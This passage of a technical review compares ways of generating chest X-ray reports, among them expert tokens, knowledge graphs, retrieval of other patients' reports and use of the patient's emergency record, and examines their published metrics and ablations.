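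The measure used for voting also affects the published results. Wang and colleagues tried four text-overlap measures, including CIDEr and BLEU, on MIMIC-CXR, and voting by each measure gave the highest score on that measure. They acknowledge that the vote is directly related to the final evaluation metrics. None of these tests measured whether the winning report was more clinically accurate.

### Are the tokens like a panel of specialists?

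Agreement among specialists is informative because they tend to make different mistakes. If seven readers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time, compared with 70% if all seven always make the same mistakes.

METransformer's tokens share almost everything that could cause a mistake. They work from the same image, pass through the same encoder and learn from the same reports. Going from one token to seven adds about 7,000 parameters to a network of 152 million, so each token has only about a thousand parameters of its own. The tokens also exchange information before the network writes any report. The orthogonality loss pushes their vectors apart, but the standard word-prediction loss trains every token to reproduce the same radiologist-written report.

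The tokens don't seem to have fixed specialties either. In one example that Wang and colleagues plot, token 2 focuses on the angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, where a small effusion can show up. In another patient's image, token 0 focuses on that area.

A vote among such tokens can still filter out accidental errors. Seven separately trained copies of the one-token network also learn from the same data, yet voting among them raised BLEU on IU X-Ray from 0.163 to 0.170. The seven-token network reached 0.172 with about a seventh as many parameters. But voting can't correct an error that all the tokens learned. For example, if all seven learn from the training reports to leave out a rare finding, their agreement isn't evidence that the finding is absent.

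Wang and colleagues tried one, three, five, seven and nine tokens. Text-overlap scores generally improved up to seven tokens. On IU X-Ray, CIDEr rose from 0.346 with one token to 0.435 with seven, then fell with nine. They attribute the drop to the orthogonality loss, which forces each token towards a different region, so some of the extra tokens end up on irrelevant parts of the image. Pushing the tokens apart too hard also lowered scores. On MIMIC-CXR, BLEU fell from 0.124 to 0.119 when the weight of the orthogonality loss rose from 2 to 4.

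On MIMIC-CXR, METransformer has a precision of 0.364, a recall of 0.309 and a clinical F1 of 0.311, each about 0.03 higher than R2GenCMN's. However, the two models also differ in their image encoder and form of attention. In the ablations, the expert tokens and their orthogonality loss account for most of the gain in text overlap, and the vote accounts for a small part. The ablations don't measure clinical accuracy, so how much the tokens contribute to it is unknown.

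### Graphs that people wrote

A knowledge graph consists of terms, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. *When Radiology Report Generation Meets Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents one of the first for chest X-ray reports. The researchers picked 20 keywords from reports, such as "effusion", "pneumonia" and "medical device", and grouped most of them by organ. They are computer scientists, and they cite an online introduction to chest radiology as their medical source.

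In this graph, an edge means only that two findings concern the same part of the body. The network computes features for each finding from the image, then mixes them with the features of neighbouring findings. Because people drew the edges, a doctor can check them, but a doctor cannot check the numbers that pass along them, which the network learns to compute in training.

Heart failure can enlarge the heart, fill the lungs with fluid and cause pleural effusions, so it fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' assumption that findings in different organs should have little to do with one another. The graph puts these three findings in separate groups, so they can influence one another only through a general node that connects to everything. It also cannot represent that one finding causes another, or that an effusion is small or on the left.

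*Exploring and Distilling Posterior and Prior Knowledge for Radiology Report Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reused the 20-finding graph in a system called PPKED, which also retrieves the reports of 100 similar images. For every word, the decoder computes one weight between 0 and 1 for the graph and another for the reports. The graph's average weight was 0.81 in sentences about abnormalities and 0.27 in sentences about normal anatomy, compared with 0.63 and 0.44 for the retrieved reports. This difference makes sense, since most of the graph's nodes are abnormalities, while old reports also contain standard wording for normal anatomy. However, the weights only measure how much of each source entered the calculation, not whether it made the sentence more accurate.

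Doctors guided the construction of the graph in *KiUT* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023). Its edges reflect how symptoms correlate, what they look like and where they occur. To adapt the graph to the patient, a classifier estimates the probability of each symptom from the image, and KiUT multiplies the symptom's vector by that probability. If pneumothorax has a probability of 0.05, its node contributes very little. The adapted graph enters at the last stage of decoding, alongside the image features and the output of a language model that processes the words written so far.

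A larger source is the set of 500 MIMIC-CXR reports that radiologists annotated for RadGraph. *Knowledge Matters* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses 1,508 triplets about 239 terms from these annotations, such as "opacity – suggestive of – atelectasis", as "general knowledge", which is the same for every patient. For "specific knowledge", the system finds the ten training cases whose predicted diseases are most similar to those predicted for the current image. It extracts the medical terms from the reports of those cases and looks them up in a set of 67,722 triplets that a program extracted from the training reports.

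A triplet can express more than an edge between two findings in the same organ, but it comes from a sentence about one patient and may not hold in general. Yang and colleagues give "pneumothorax suggestive of bleeding" as one example. A pneumothorax is not in itself a sign of bleeding, although the two can occur together after an injury.

### GraphRAG-Rad and a graph of four million edges

PrimeKG is a general biomedical graph that its makers assembled from 20 existing resources, and nobody designed it for radiology reports. It has 129,375 nodes and about four million edges, and covers 17,080 diseases along with proteins, drugs and symptoms. A network can't usefully process all of this for each scan. Safari, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-Rad*, therefore retrieve a small part of it in three steps:

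1. An image network converts a chest CT image into a query vector.
2. The program compares the query with a vector for the name of every node and keeps the 20 nodes with the highest cosine similarity.
3. It adds all the edges that PrimeKG contains between those 20 nodes.

During training, the program finds PrimeKG terms in the radiologist's report and moves the image's query closer to a vector that represents them. After training, it retrieves nodes from the image alone. A reasoning module then attends to the retrieved nodes several times, and the program displays the most heavily weighted node at each step. For one patient, the result was "Ground-Glass Opacity → Viral Pneumonia → COVID-19".

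The arrows in this sequence show the order in which the nodes received the most attention, although the sequence looks like a medical argument. The arrows don't necessarily follow a path through PrimeKG, because the formula scores all the retrieved nodes at every step and does not require an edge between one choice and the next.

Finally, a gate sets the balance between image and graph:

context = λ × image features + (1 − λ) × reasoning result

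Safari and colleagues call this a "hallucination check". They describe a low-contrast scan that the image encoder read as normal and the reasoning module read as an infection. The gate fell to 0.25, so the graph dominated, and they say this suppressed the visual error. But PrimeKG contains no information about this patient. The reasoning module starts from the same image features as the encoder, and the image also determined which nodes it could use. As with METransformer's tokens, the two readings aren't independent, and trusting the graph over a poor image could just as easily produce a false finding of infection as reveal a real one.

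Despite its size, PrimeKG also lacks details that a report needs. A node for pleural effusion can be connected to many diseases without indicating how much fluid the patient has or on which side. Safari and colleagues note that the program can't retrieve a disease that is missing from the graph, and that a single query may fail for patients with several diseases.

### How much the graphs help

The ablations compare each system with and without its graph, mostly by BLEU.

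| System | Test data | BLEU without | BLEU with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | IU X-Ray | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| PPKED, graph added to the basic network | IU X-Ray | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| KiUT, graph and extra language model together | MIMIC-CXR | 0.099 | 0.113 |
| Yang and colleagues, general knowledge | MIMIC-CXR | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| GraphRAG-Rad | COV-CTR | 0.535 | 0.625 |

On chest X-rays, the graphs alone add 0.003 or 0.004. In PPKED, retrieved reports helped more than the graph, raising BLEU from 0.133 to 0.146 on their own. Zhang and colleagues also scored how well the reports matched on disease mentions, and that score rose from 0.462 to 0.478. They attribute their gains entirely to the graph, but adding a graph also adds layers to the network, which might help even if the graph's edges were meaningless.

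GraphRAG-Rad addresses this objection with a control that replaces the retrieved graph with a random one. BLEU fell to 0.512, lower than with no graph at all, so the content of the graph matters and irrelevant knowledge makes the results worse. The evidence is still narrow, because COV-CTR has only 728 CT images, all labelled by whether the patient had COVID-19, and only 109 are in the test set. Safari and colleagues also don't report clinical F1 or how often the program retrieved the right nodes.

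Of the five teams, only Yang and colleagues report clinical F1 in their ablation. On MIMIC-CXR, their full system scores 0.371. It scores 0.368 without the general facts that radiologists annotated, and 0.352 without the specific knowledge chosen for the patient. The specific knowledge therefore contributed more, even though a program had extracted it. F1 fell most, to 0.317, when the system kept the terms but ignored the relations between them. This is lower than the score without any general knowledge, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an incomplete graph may bias the network.

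Two systems from the same team allow an unusually close comparison between written and learned knowledge. *Knowledge Matters* announces a later system that will store knowledge automatically during training, as M2KT does. M2KT's clinical F1 is 0.352, slightly below the graph-based system's 0.371. Because the two systems also differ in other ways, this is only weak evidence that the graph is better, but it does suggest that M2KT saved labor without improving clinical accuracy.

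KiUT and METransformer are similarly close, with a clinical F1 of 0.321 for the doctors' graph and 0.311 for the learned tokens.

### EKAGen: one real report for each disease

Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-level Expert Knowledge and Aggregate Discriminative Attention for Radiology Report Generation*, describe a system, EKAGen, that falls between written and learned knowledge. Its "expert knowledge" comes from radiologists' reports, but the decoder receives it as numbers. The program first converts every training report into vectors and averages the reports for each disease:

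P = (1/N) × (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(x_N))

Here N is the number of reports that mention the disease, and F(x) is the vector form of report x. The program then replaces the average with the real report whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it, because an average of many reports corresponds to no actual wording. On IU X-Ray, the basic network had a BLEU score of 0.149. Adding the averages gave 0.148, and adding the nearest real reports instead gave 0.156.

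For a new image, a classifier estimates the probability of each disease. If the probability is above that disease's threshold, the program passes the vectors of the stored report to the decoder; otherwise it passes zeros. This selection raised BLEU further, to 0.170.

Someone could trace each set of vectors to its source report, which is impossible with an expert token. But every patient whose image triggers the pneumonia label gets the same pneumonia report. That report was written about another patient and may mention a side, a severity or a second disease that doesn't apply.

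The hard threshold makes the classifier's mistakes important. Suppose a patient has pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) but no pneumonia, and the classifier gets the two slightly wrong. KiUT's method and EKAGen's would treat the same probabilities differently:

| Disease | Truth | Classifier's probability | KiUT's method | EKAGen's method, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Present | 0.45 | Edema vector at 45% strength | Zeros |
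| Pneumonia | Absent | 0.55 | Pneumonia vector at 55% strength | All the vectors of a real pneumonia report |

KiUT's decoder would still receive a signal for edema, but EKAGen would give its decoder text knowledge about only the wrong disease, at the same strength as if the classifier had assigned that disease a 99% probability. Its decoder also receives the image, so it might still describe the edema correctly, depending on how heavily it learned to rely on the stored reports. Bu and colleagues do not test this, but they could by supplying wrong labels and counting the resulting false findings.

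EKAGen's clinical F1 of 0.499 on MIMIC-CXR is probably not comparable with KiUT's 0.321, because the two seem to be calculated differently. EKAGen's precision of 0.517 and recall of 0.483 give 0.499 in the standard F1 formula. KiUT's precision and recall would give 0.342, so its published F1 is probably a macro-F1, which tends to be lower. EKAGen also has an attention map that highlights suspicious regions, and a training method in which one copy of the network guides the training of another. On IU X-Ray, these two additions raised BLEU from 0.170 to 0.203, a larger gain than the stored reports gave. Better use of the image may also explain much of the clinical score. *Seeing What Matters* (2026), which mainly examines likely lesions at higher resolution, reaches an F1 of 0.531, apparently by the same calculation as EKAGen.

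Some of the newest systems look up written knowledge only after they have drafted a report. *CliQ-RRG* (2026) contrasts this approach with KiUT and EKAGen, which add knowledge during decoding. It uses the draft and the predicted disease labels to search a medical graph, then has a language model reorganize the results into questions and answers. In *MAC-RRG* (2026), a program picks out the medical terms in the draft and retrieves matching triplets that a person can read. In one example, the draft mentions an enlarged heart shadow, possible edema and a small left effusion, and the program looks up facts about each. Because the search depends on the draft's terms, it might have missed the effusion if the draft had omitted it. It would also have retrieved accurate facts about an effusion the patient did not have if the draft had invented one.

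## The case for retrieving other patients' reports

EKAGen stores one report for each disease, while a retrieval system stores every available report, often more than 100,000, and searches for those that best fit the current image. Supporters point out that a radiologist wrote every stored sentence about a real X-ray. In *Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval*, Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2026) argue that restricting the output to human-written text lowers the chance of invented findings, and that this approach works without a large language model.

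Rare findings are a large part of the argument. A network that has seen only forty examples of a condition may never learn to describe it, but each of those forty reports already contains a usable description. The stored text is also readable, so a doctor who doubts a sentence can check the report it was based on. And a hospital can change the collection without retraining the language model that writes the reports, an advantage that Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) cite for retrieval in general in *RA-RRG*. By contrast, there is no clean way to remove one patient's data from M2KT's matrix.

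All of this depends on the program finding the right text. A well-worded sentence that is true of the patient it describes can still be false of the current patient.

### How the search works

To compare an image with a text, a retrieval system uses two encoders that turn images and reports into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. According to the 2024 review by Sloan and colleagues, the encoders in CXR-RePaiR, an influential system from 2021, were trained first on ordinary pictures and captions, then on X-rays and reports. Training increased the product of the two embeddings when the report belonged to the image.

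A typical system then works as follows:

1. It computes an embedding for every stored report and saves it.
2. When a new X-ray arrives, it computes an embedding for the image.
3. It ranks the stored reports by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the image's.
4. It passes the top few reports to a language model, sometimes along with the image.
5. The language model writes the new report.

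For an image embedding q and a report embedding d, the similarity is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

where the bars denote the length of each embedding as a vector. Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers, and that a patient with a small left pleural effusion and no other abnormality has the image embedding (2, 1, 2), which has length 3.

| Stored report | Embedding | Length | Product with the image | Cosine similarity |
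|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. Pacemaker in place. | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
| The heart is moderately enlarged. No effusion. | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 11 | 0.73 |
| The lungs are clear. No effusion. | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |

Dividing by the lengths matters here because the product alone would rank the enlarged heart second. If the system passes on the top two reports, the language model receives two correct descriptions of the effusion and one mention of a pacemaker that this patient doesn't have. It might leave the pacemaker out because only one report mentions it, but it can't check without the image. Retrieval can cause false findings in this way because image similarity follows anatomy more than disease, as Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Retrieval Hurts*.

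### From copying reports to rewriting them

CXR-RePaiR retrieved text from stored reports instead of writing it with a language model. In the version that *LaB-RAG* (2024) uses as a baseline, the output is the highest-ranked stored report. In *Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Endo, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) tested the system on CheXpert, a dataset from a different hospital, and got an average clinical F1 of 0.352, matching or beating earlier generators on clinical measures. When they cut down the collection of stored reports, the system produced reports 70% faster than the best generative model and performed about as well as before, so much of the original collection was probably redundant.

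A copied report can also contain comparisons with another patient's earlier exams, such as a statement that an effusion is unchanged. CXR-ReDonE, a 2022 successor, therefore removed references to earlier exams from both the training reports and the stored ones, which improved the results. X-REM, from 2023, instead changed the ranking by replacing cosine similarity with the score of a network that processes the image and a candidate report together.

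Also in 2023, Ranjit and colleagues added a general-purpose language model. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), their system uses CXR-ReDonE's encoders to find three stored impressions and puts them into the instructions for a GPT model, which writes the report. A user can ask for a particular format or emphasis, which a system that copies reports can't offer. But the GPT model works only from the retrieved text, and its better writing did little to make up for poorly chosen impressions. With GPT-4, the system had a RadGraph F1 of 0.106, barely above the 0.09 that Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi list for CXR-RePaiR, though the two figures may come from different test reports.

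### Teaching the search to match facts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, worked on the choice of source. Their system, FactMM-RAG, learns from pairs of reports on different patients that state the same facts. To find such pairs, they run RadGraph's annotation network on 125,417 training reports. For two reports with the same diagnostic label, they treat each marked term or relation as an item and compute

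s = 2 × (items in common) / (items in report 1 + items in report 2)

If one report has 10 items, another has 14, and they share 9, then s = 18/24 = 0.75. Sun and colleagues discard pairs below a threshold and keep the two best matches for each report.

They then train the encoder to place each image close to the reports that match it factually. The penalty for one match is

L = −log [ e^(f⁺/τ) / (e^(f⁺/τ) + Σ e^(f⁻/τ)) ]

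Here f⁺ is the cosine similarity between the image and the matching report, each f⁻ is its similarity to another report in the same training batch, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly small differences count. If τ is 0.1, the matching report's similarity is 0.8 and the only other report's is 0.7, the penalty is 0.31. If training lowers the other report's similarity to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.05.

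For a new patient, FactMM-RAG retrieves one report and gives it, with the image, to LLaVA, a general vision-language model that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned for this task. They also tested returning the retrieved report unchanged. The clinical F1 scores below are for MIMIC-CXR and cover only five common findings.

| Search method | Retrieved report returned unchanged | Retrieved report and image given to LLaVA |
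|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 0.496 |
| CLIP, trained on general images | 0.341 | 0.507 |
| MedCLIP, trained with diagnostic labels | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| Same encoder as FactMM-RAG, without factual pairs | 0.550 | 0.537 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.605 | 0.602 |
| Best possible report | 0.992 | 0.972 |

Retrieval with FactMM-RAG raises F1 by 0.106 over LLaVA alone, and the factual pairs account for 0.065 of that. With CLIP, a weak search method, LLaVA scores about the same as with no retrieval, and it probably learned during fine-tuning to ignore the reports. With the better search methods, LLaVA scores slightly lower on the five findings than a system that just copies the retrieved report.

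The last row is an upper limit that no working system could reach, because Sun and colleagues chose each stored report by comparing it with the test patient's real one. It shows that for nearly every patient, some stored report is correct on all five findings. Yet these ideal reports, returned unchanged, reach a RadGraph F1 of only 0.429, so they still differ from the real ones in many details. In one of the paper's examples, FactMM-RAG correctly describes a pacemaker and where its leads end, but reports an effusion only on the left when the patient has one on each side. A better search could fix many wrong diagnoses, but it can't return a report that matches the patient in every detail if none is stored.

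*Learnable Retrieval Enhanced Visual-Text Alignment and Fusion for Radiology Report Generation* also trains the search, citing the needs of rare diseases. A general encoder lacks medical knowledge, so it may retrieve the report of a patient whose image looks similar but who has a different disease. The system, REVTAF, labels each of 18 disease categories in a report as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. It measures the distance between two reports by how many of these labels differ. The network learns to rank images so that the nearest image also has the nearest report by this measure.

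The trained search raised clinical F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.562 to 0.571, and the full system, which also aligns text with image regions, reached 0.592. The baseline was a version of PromptMRG, a 2024 generator that already retrieved reports by fixed similarity, so the 0.009 gain probably comes from better ranking rather than from retrieval itself. The paper's main results don't separate rare diseases from common ones, so they don't test its central justification.

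### Retrieving phrases

Park and colleagues object to retrieving whole reports because a report usually describes several independent findings, so retrieving it for one finding brings in the others too. Sentences have the same problem on a smaller scale. RA-RRG therefore breaks the training reports into short phrases, such as "no pneumothorax", that each describe a single finding.

Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, extracts the phrases. It receives the findings section of a report and a rough list of phrases from RadGraph, with instructions to keep every significant finding and remove comparisons. For example, "A right thoracostomy tube is unchanged in position" becomes "right thoracostomy tube in place". The resulting bank contains 243,064 different phrases, with about seven for each training image.

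The phrases are no longer a radiologist's own words, and the rewriting can change their meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the radiologist wrote that the borders of the heart and mediastinum "remain minimally changed", and Llama rewrote this as "cardiac and mediastinal borders unremarkable". In another, Llama turned an effusion that was "likely unchanged" into "maybe small right pleural effusion", which shifts the doubt from whether the effusion had changed to whether it existed.

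To search the bank, RA-RRG computes 50 embeddings from the image, each with a probability that it stands for a finding worth reporting. It discards embeddings with a probability below 0.4 and looks up the nearest stored phrase for each of the others. GPT-4o then turns the retrieved phrases into a report without seeing the image. During training, an algorithm pairs the 50 embeddings with the phrases from the radiologist's report to give the best overall match.

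On MIMIC-CXR, RA-RRG has a micro-F1 of 0.585 and a macro-F1 of 0.417, compared with 0.581 and 0.388 for M4CXR, a vision-language model from some of the same researchers. RA-RRG's BLEU score is only 0.080, partly because it leaves out the comparisons that the reference reports contain.

### What the language model adds and removes

GPT-4o receives only the retrieved phrases, so search errors are easy to separate from writing errors. Park and colleagues scored the phrases, joined with full stops, and then scored the finished reports.

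| | Retrieved phrases | Finished report |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 | 0.588 | 0.585 |
| Precision | 0.517 | 0.519 |
| Recall | 0.681 | 0.671 |
| Specificity | 0.878 | 0.881 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.257 | 0.267 |

Specificity is the share of absent findings that the text correctly leaves out. For every 100 positive findings in the radiologists' reports, the phrases contain about 68 correct findings and 64 wrong ones, and the finished reports contain about 67 and 62. GPT-4o therefore added and removed few errors. These are net figures, so some added and removed errors could cancel out, but the paper's examples fit the same pattern. In one, the search returned "pulmonary vascular congestion", which the radiologist had not mentioned, and GPT-4o included it in the report.

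This result supports one part of the case for retrieval, that a language model working from a list of findings mostly keeps to the list. But nearly half of the positive findings on the list were already wrong, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can't recover from errors in the search.

The choice of language model also made almost no difference. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters had micro-F1 scores of 0.582, 0.585 and 0.586. The image encoder mattered far more. Micro-F1 was 0.470 with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on many kinds of biomedical images, and 0.574 with an encoder of the same type trained on chest X-rays. So although RA-RRG takes its text from documents, its accuracy depends mainly on the learned weights that select the text.

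If the language model contributes so little to accuracy, a system might do without one. Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi's system, STAR3, assembles reports from sentences in the training reports. It divides the chest into 29 regions, decides which ones to mention and whether each looks normal, and retrieves one sentence for each. The search also uses the patient's earlier X-ray and the reason for the exam. STAR3 has a RadGraph F1 of 0.209, more than twice CXR-RePaiR's. Its top-ranked sentence matched the radiologist's wording only 20% of the time but had the same labelled findings 75% of the time, which suggests that many stored sentences are interchangeable.

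### Fabricated comparisons

Park and colleagues also tested whether their phrases prevent comparisons with exams the system never received. They gave each system only one image and counted the reports that contained certain words. The middle column shows results for a version of their system that retrieves full sentences and has no language model.

| Word | PromptMRG | Retrieved sentences | RA-RRG |
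|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 24.4% | 73.5% | 0.03% |
| again | 12.9% | 27.9% | 0% |
| prior | 7.7% | 24.3% | 1.0% |
| previous | 22.7% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| increased | 7.0% | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The middle column weakens the claim that human-written text prevents invention. Radiologists wrote those sentences, yet almost three-quarters of the resulting reports described something as unchanged when there was no earlier image to compare. RA-RRG almost eliminates this problem, partly because a second instruction tells GPT-4o to avoid comparisons.

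"Increased" is the exception. Park and colleagues point out that the word can describe a departure from normal that is visible in a single image, as in "increased interstitial marking". That phrase accounts for 278 of the word's 869 uses, and Park and colleagues don't classify the others.

The phrases did less to prevent other false findings. Compared with the sentence version, RA-RRG raised recall, averaged over reports, from 0.557 to 0.599, but precision stayed at 0.49. RadGraph precision for medical terms rose from 0.311 to 0.334. The final system also has an additional image encoder and other training improvements, so the phrases may not account for all the gains. In a more controlled comparison, with the same encoder and no language model, switching from sentences to phrases raised macro-F1 from 0.377 to 0.412 and left micro-F1 at about 0.57.

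Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi object that when an earlier exam does exist, removing comparisons throws away the information doctors need to follow a disease over time.

### Training cost

RA-RRG took 18 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor) to train, compared with 208 for M4CXR and 224 for LLaVA-Rad, another vision-language model for chest X-rays. The LLaVA-Rad figure comes from an older type of processor, so the real difference is smaller. The 18 hours cover only the search component, not the extraction of phrases from the training reports with Llama or the earlier training of the image encoders, which RA-RRG uses unchanged. Even so, a hospital research group with one processor could retrain the search component. Writing reports with GPT-4o is cheap, at about 485 reports per dollar.

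Short phrases have a practical advantage over full reports. MIMIC-CXR's licence forbids researchers from sending reports to outside companies, so Park and colleagues extracted the phrases with Llama on their own hardware. They judged that the phrases contained nothing specific to a patient and could be sent to GPT-4o.

### AR-RRG: searching by lesion and by region

*AR-RRG* combines a Template Bank of whole reports, which supplies the structure, with a second bank of descriptions of individual lesions.

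A detector first draws boxes around possible lesions of eight kinds. Only 790 training images had boxes drawn by people, so the detector also learned from its own predictions on 112,425 others. The program excluded from training any predicted box in an implausible place, such as a box for an enlarged heart outside the outline of the heart. For each box in a new image, the system retrieves the three most similar lesion descriptions, preferably of the same kind of lesion.

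The system then looks up the ten most similar training images to try to recover findings that the detector missed. If more than six of those patients had the same disease, it adds that disease to the list. Next it retrieves a whole report with the same diseases as the list or, if there isn't one, a report that mentions other diseases too. Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, receives all this text with a compressed version of the image.

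The full system scores 0.152 BLEU on MIMIC-CXR, higher than the 21 other systems in the comparison. On IU X-Ray, it scores 0.201 without training on that dataset, while the best competitor scores 0.193 after training on it. The ablations on MIMIC-CXR add one component at a time.

| Components | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected lesions only | 0.543 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.036 |
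| + whole report | 0.548 | 0.172 | 0.145 | 0.040 |
| + lesion descriptions | 0.526 | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.078 |
| + diseases of similar patients | 0.582 | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.074 |
| + image input and fine-tuning | 0.630 | 0.348 | 0.352 | 0.152 |

The whole retrieved report adds almost nothing. The lesion descriptions make the text more detailed and closer to the radiologist's, but micro-F1 falls by 0.022, which the paper attributes to a possible bias in the style of the retrieved text. The detector may be another cause, since the search starts from the boxes it draws. On a scale from 0 to 100 for finding and locating lesions, the detector scores 21 overall and only 2 for lung opacity.

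The last step, which lets Mistral use the image and trains it on 62,485 image-report pairs, brings the largest gain in RadGraph F1 and BLEU. The improvement therefore comes from learned weights as well as from what the system retrieves. The paper doesn't test the trained model without retrieval, so it's unclear how much the retrieved documents still contribute.

The step that adds diseases from similar patients raises micro-F1 by 0.056, with 1,087 more correct findings and 625 more false ones. In one example, an intensive care patient had two tubes and a central line, which the detector can't recognise because devices are not among its eight categories. Before this step, the system wrote that the patient had no support devices. Afterwards it named all three correctly, but at that stage it had inferred them from other patients, without evidence from this patient's image.

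### Rare findings and new databases

The results for individual findings are a problem for the claim that retrieval covers rare conditions. These are the scores for the phrases that RA-RRG retrieves, before GPT-4o rewrites them:

| Finding | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.895 | 0.604 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.615 | 0.277 |
| Lung lesion | 0.191 | 0.313 |
| Fracture | 0.191 | 0.201 |

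The search misses four out of five fractures, although fractures appear in the training reports that supply the phrases. Retrieval can provide the wording for a rare finding, but the network first has to recognise the finding in the image, and it has few examples to learn from.

AR-RRG's use of similar patients has the same difficulty. For consolidation, lung lesions, fractures and the less common disorders of the lung's lining, it added 33 correct findings and 78 false ones. A rare disease seldom appears in seven of ten similar patients, so this kind of vote mostly favours common diseases. AR-RRG has a higher micro-F1 than RA-RRG but a lower macro-F1 (0.348 against 0.417). This fits the explanation, although the two papers used different test images.

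The encoder's ability to recognize a disease also limits what a hospital can change by editing its database. Deleting or correcting a report takes effect immediately, but if the hospital adds reports on a disease that the encoder has never learned, the search may not find them when a patient with that disease arrives. FactMM-RAG, RA-RRG and AR-RRG were all tested on X-rays from a second institution, but each still retrieved text from the Boston reports. RA-RRG's macro-F1 fell from 0.417 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.266 on IU X-Ray. Park and colleagues attribute the drop partly to labels and annotation tools that suit MIMIC-CXR better, and they did not test the system with a phrase bank built from Indiana's own reports.

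## The case for using the patient's own record

The patient's own record can show that the patient has heart failure, received a central line an hour ago and had a smaller pleural effusion last week. A report retrieved from another patient can supply good wording for an effusion, but it can't provide these facts. The patient's record also includes the question the ordering doctor wants answered. The hospital already links the record to the image, so the system doesn't need to predict which document is relevant.

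Radiologists seem to interpret images better when they have the patient's clinical information. A 2021 systematic review by Castillo and colleagues, cited in *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Nicolson, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), found that this information improved the accuracy and clinical relevance of radiologists' interpretations and their confidence in them. A program might not use the information as well as a radiologist does, but it is trained on reports by radiologists who had it.

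### Turning an emergency record into model input

Earlier generators had used the reason for the exam or a previous X-ray. Nicolson and colleagues ran the first broad test of the patient's record by linking MIMIC-CXR to the same hospital's emergency department data, which gave them 76,398 exams for training and 958 for testing. They removed every event after the X-ray and left out the table of diagnoses because it gives the outcome of the emergency visit.

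Their system, now known as CXRMate-ED, converts each part of the record into embeddings of the same length as those for image patches and words:

1. It splits free text, such as the indication, the patient's main complaint and the names of medicines, into pieces of words. Each piece has its own learned embedding, as in any language model.
2. For numbers and categories, it makes a list with one slot for each possible entry in a table. A heart rate of 93 puts 93 in the heart-rate slot, and a drug code puts a 1 in the slot for that code. Every other slot stays at 0. A small network turns the list into one embedding.
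3. It adds a marker for the source of each entry and a code for its age.
4. It places the embeddings in order of time, with the most recent closest to the report, and the decoder then writes the findings and impression.

The code for age starts from

D = 1 / √(Δ + 1)

where Δ is the number of hours between the event and the X-ray. A reading taken at the time of the X-ray gives 1, one from three hours earlier gives 0.5, and one from a day earlier gives 0.2.

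Adding the patient's record can improve or worsen the generated report, depending on how the record is encoded. In a separate comparison, images alone gave a RadGraph F1 of 0.290. Adding triage data and medicines raised it to 0.317 when entries from the same time shared one embedding, but lowered it to 0.253 when each entry had its own.

### Which parts of the record helped

The next table gives averages over ten training runs. Clinical F1 is a macro-F1. CXR-BERT similarity measures how close two reports are in overall meaning, using a network trained on radiology text.

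| Input | Clinical F1 | RadGraph F1 | CXR-BERT similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.301 | 0.245 | 0.593 |
| + triage data | 0.313 | 0.246 | 0.628 |
| + vital signs during the visit | 0.306 | 0.242 | 0.606 |
| + medicines taken before the visit | 0.321 | 0.251 | 0.647 |
| + medicines given during the visit | 0.304 | 0.242 | 0.601 |
| + indication | 0.328 | 0.250 | 0.655 |
| + history | 0.317 | 0.249 | 0.639 |
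| + one earlier exam | 0.310 | 0.247 | 0.626 |
| + triage, earlier medicines, indication and history | 0.325 | 0.255 | 0.659 |
| + those four and one earlier exam | 0.311 | 0.251 | 0.612 |

The indication, at most 75 words long, improved clinical F1 about as much as the four best sources combined. Removing any one of the four made no significant difference. They probably overlap, since a patient with heart failure may have "shortness of breath" recorded as both the main complaint and the indication, and a diuretic listed among their medicines.

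Only 62% of exams had data on vital signs taken during the visit, and only 37% had data on medicines given during it, which partly explains the weak results from both types of data. Among the exams with vital signs, adding them raised CXR-BERT similarity from 0.586 to 0.603 but slightly lowered RadGraph F1.

Radiologists rely heavily on earlier exams, but surprisingly, adding one to the other four sources made the reports worse. One earlier exam helped a little on its own. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the decoder spread its attention over too many embeddings, because one earlier exam lengthens the average input from 272 to 603. The decoder has only six layers, so a larger one might handle the longer input better.

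One of their cases shows how a patient's record can help and where it falls short. The patient's complaint included heart failure, the oxygen saturation was 90%, and the medicines included furosemide, a diuretic often prescribed for excess fluid. From the image alone, the program wrote that the lungs were clear. With the record, it reported mild pulmonary edema, as the radiologist had. The indication also mentioned a new breathing tube, but only the image could show where the tube ended. The program put the tip 4 cm above the point where the windpipe divides, while the radiologist put it at about 1.6 cm, which was too low.

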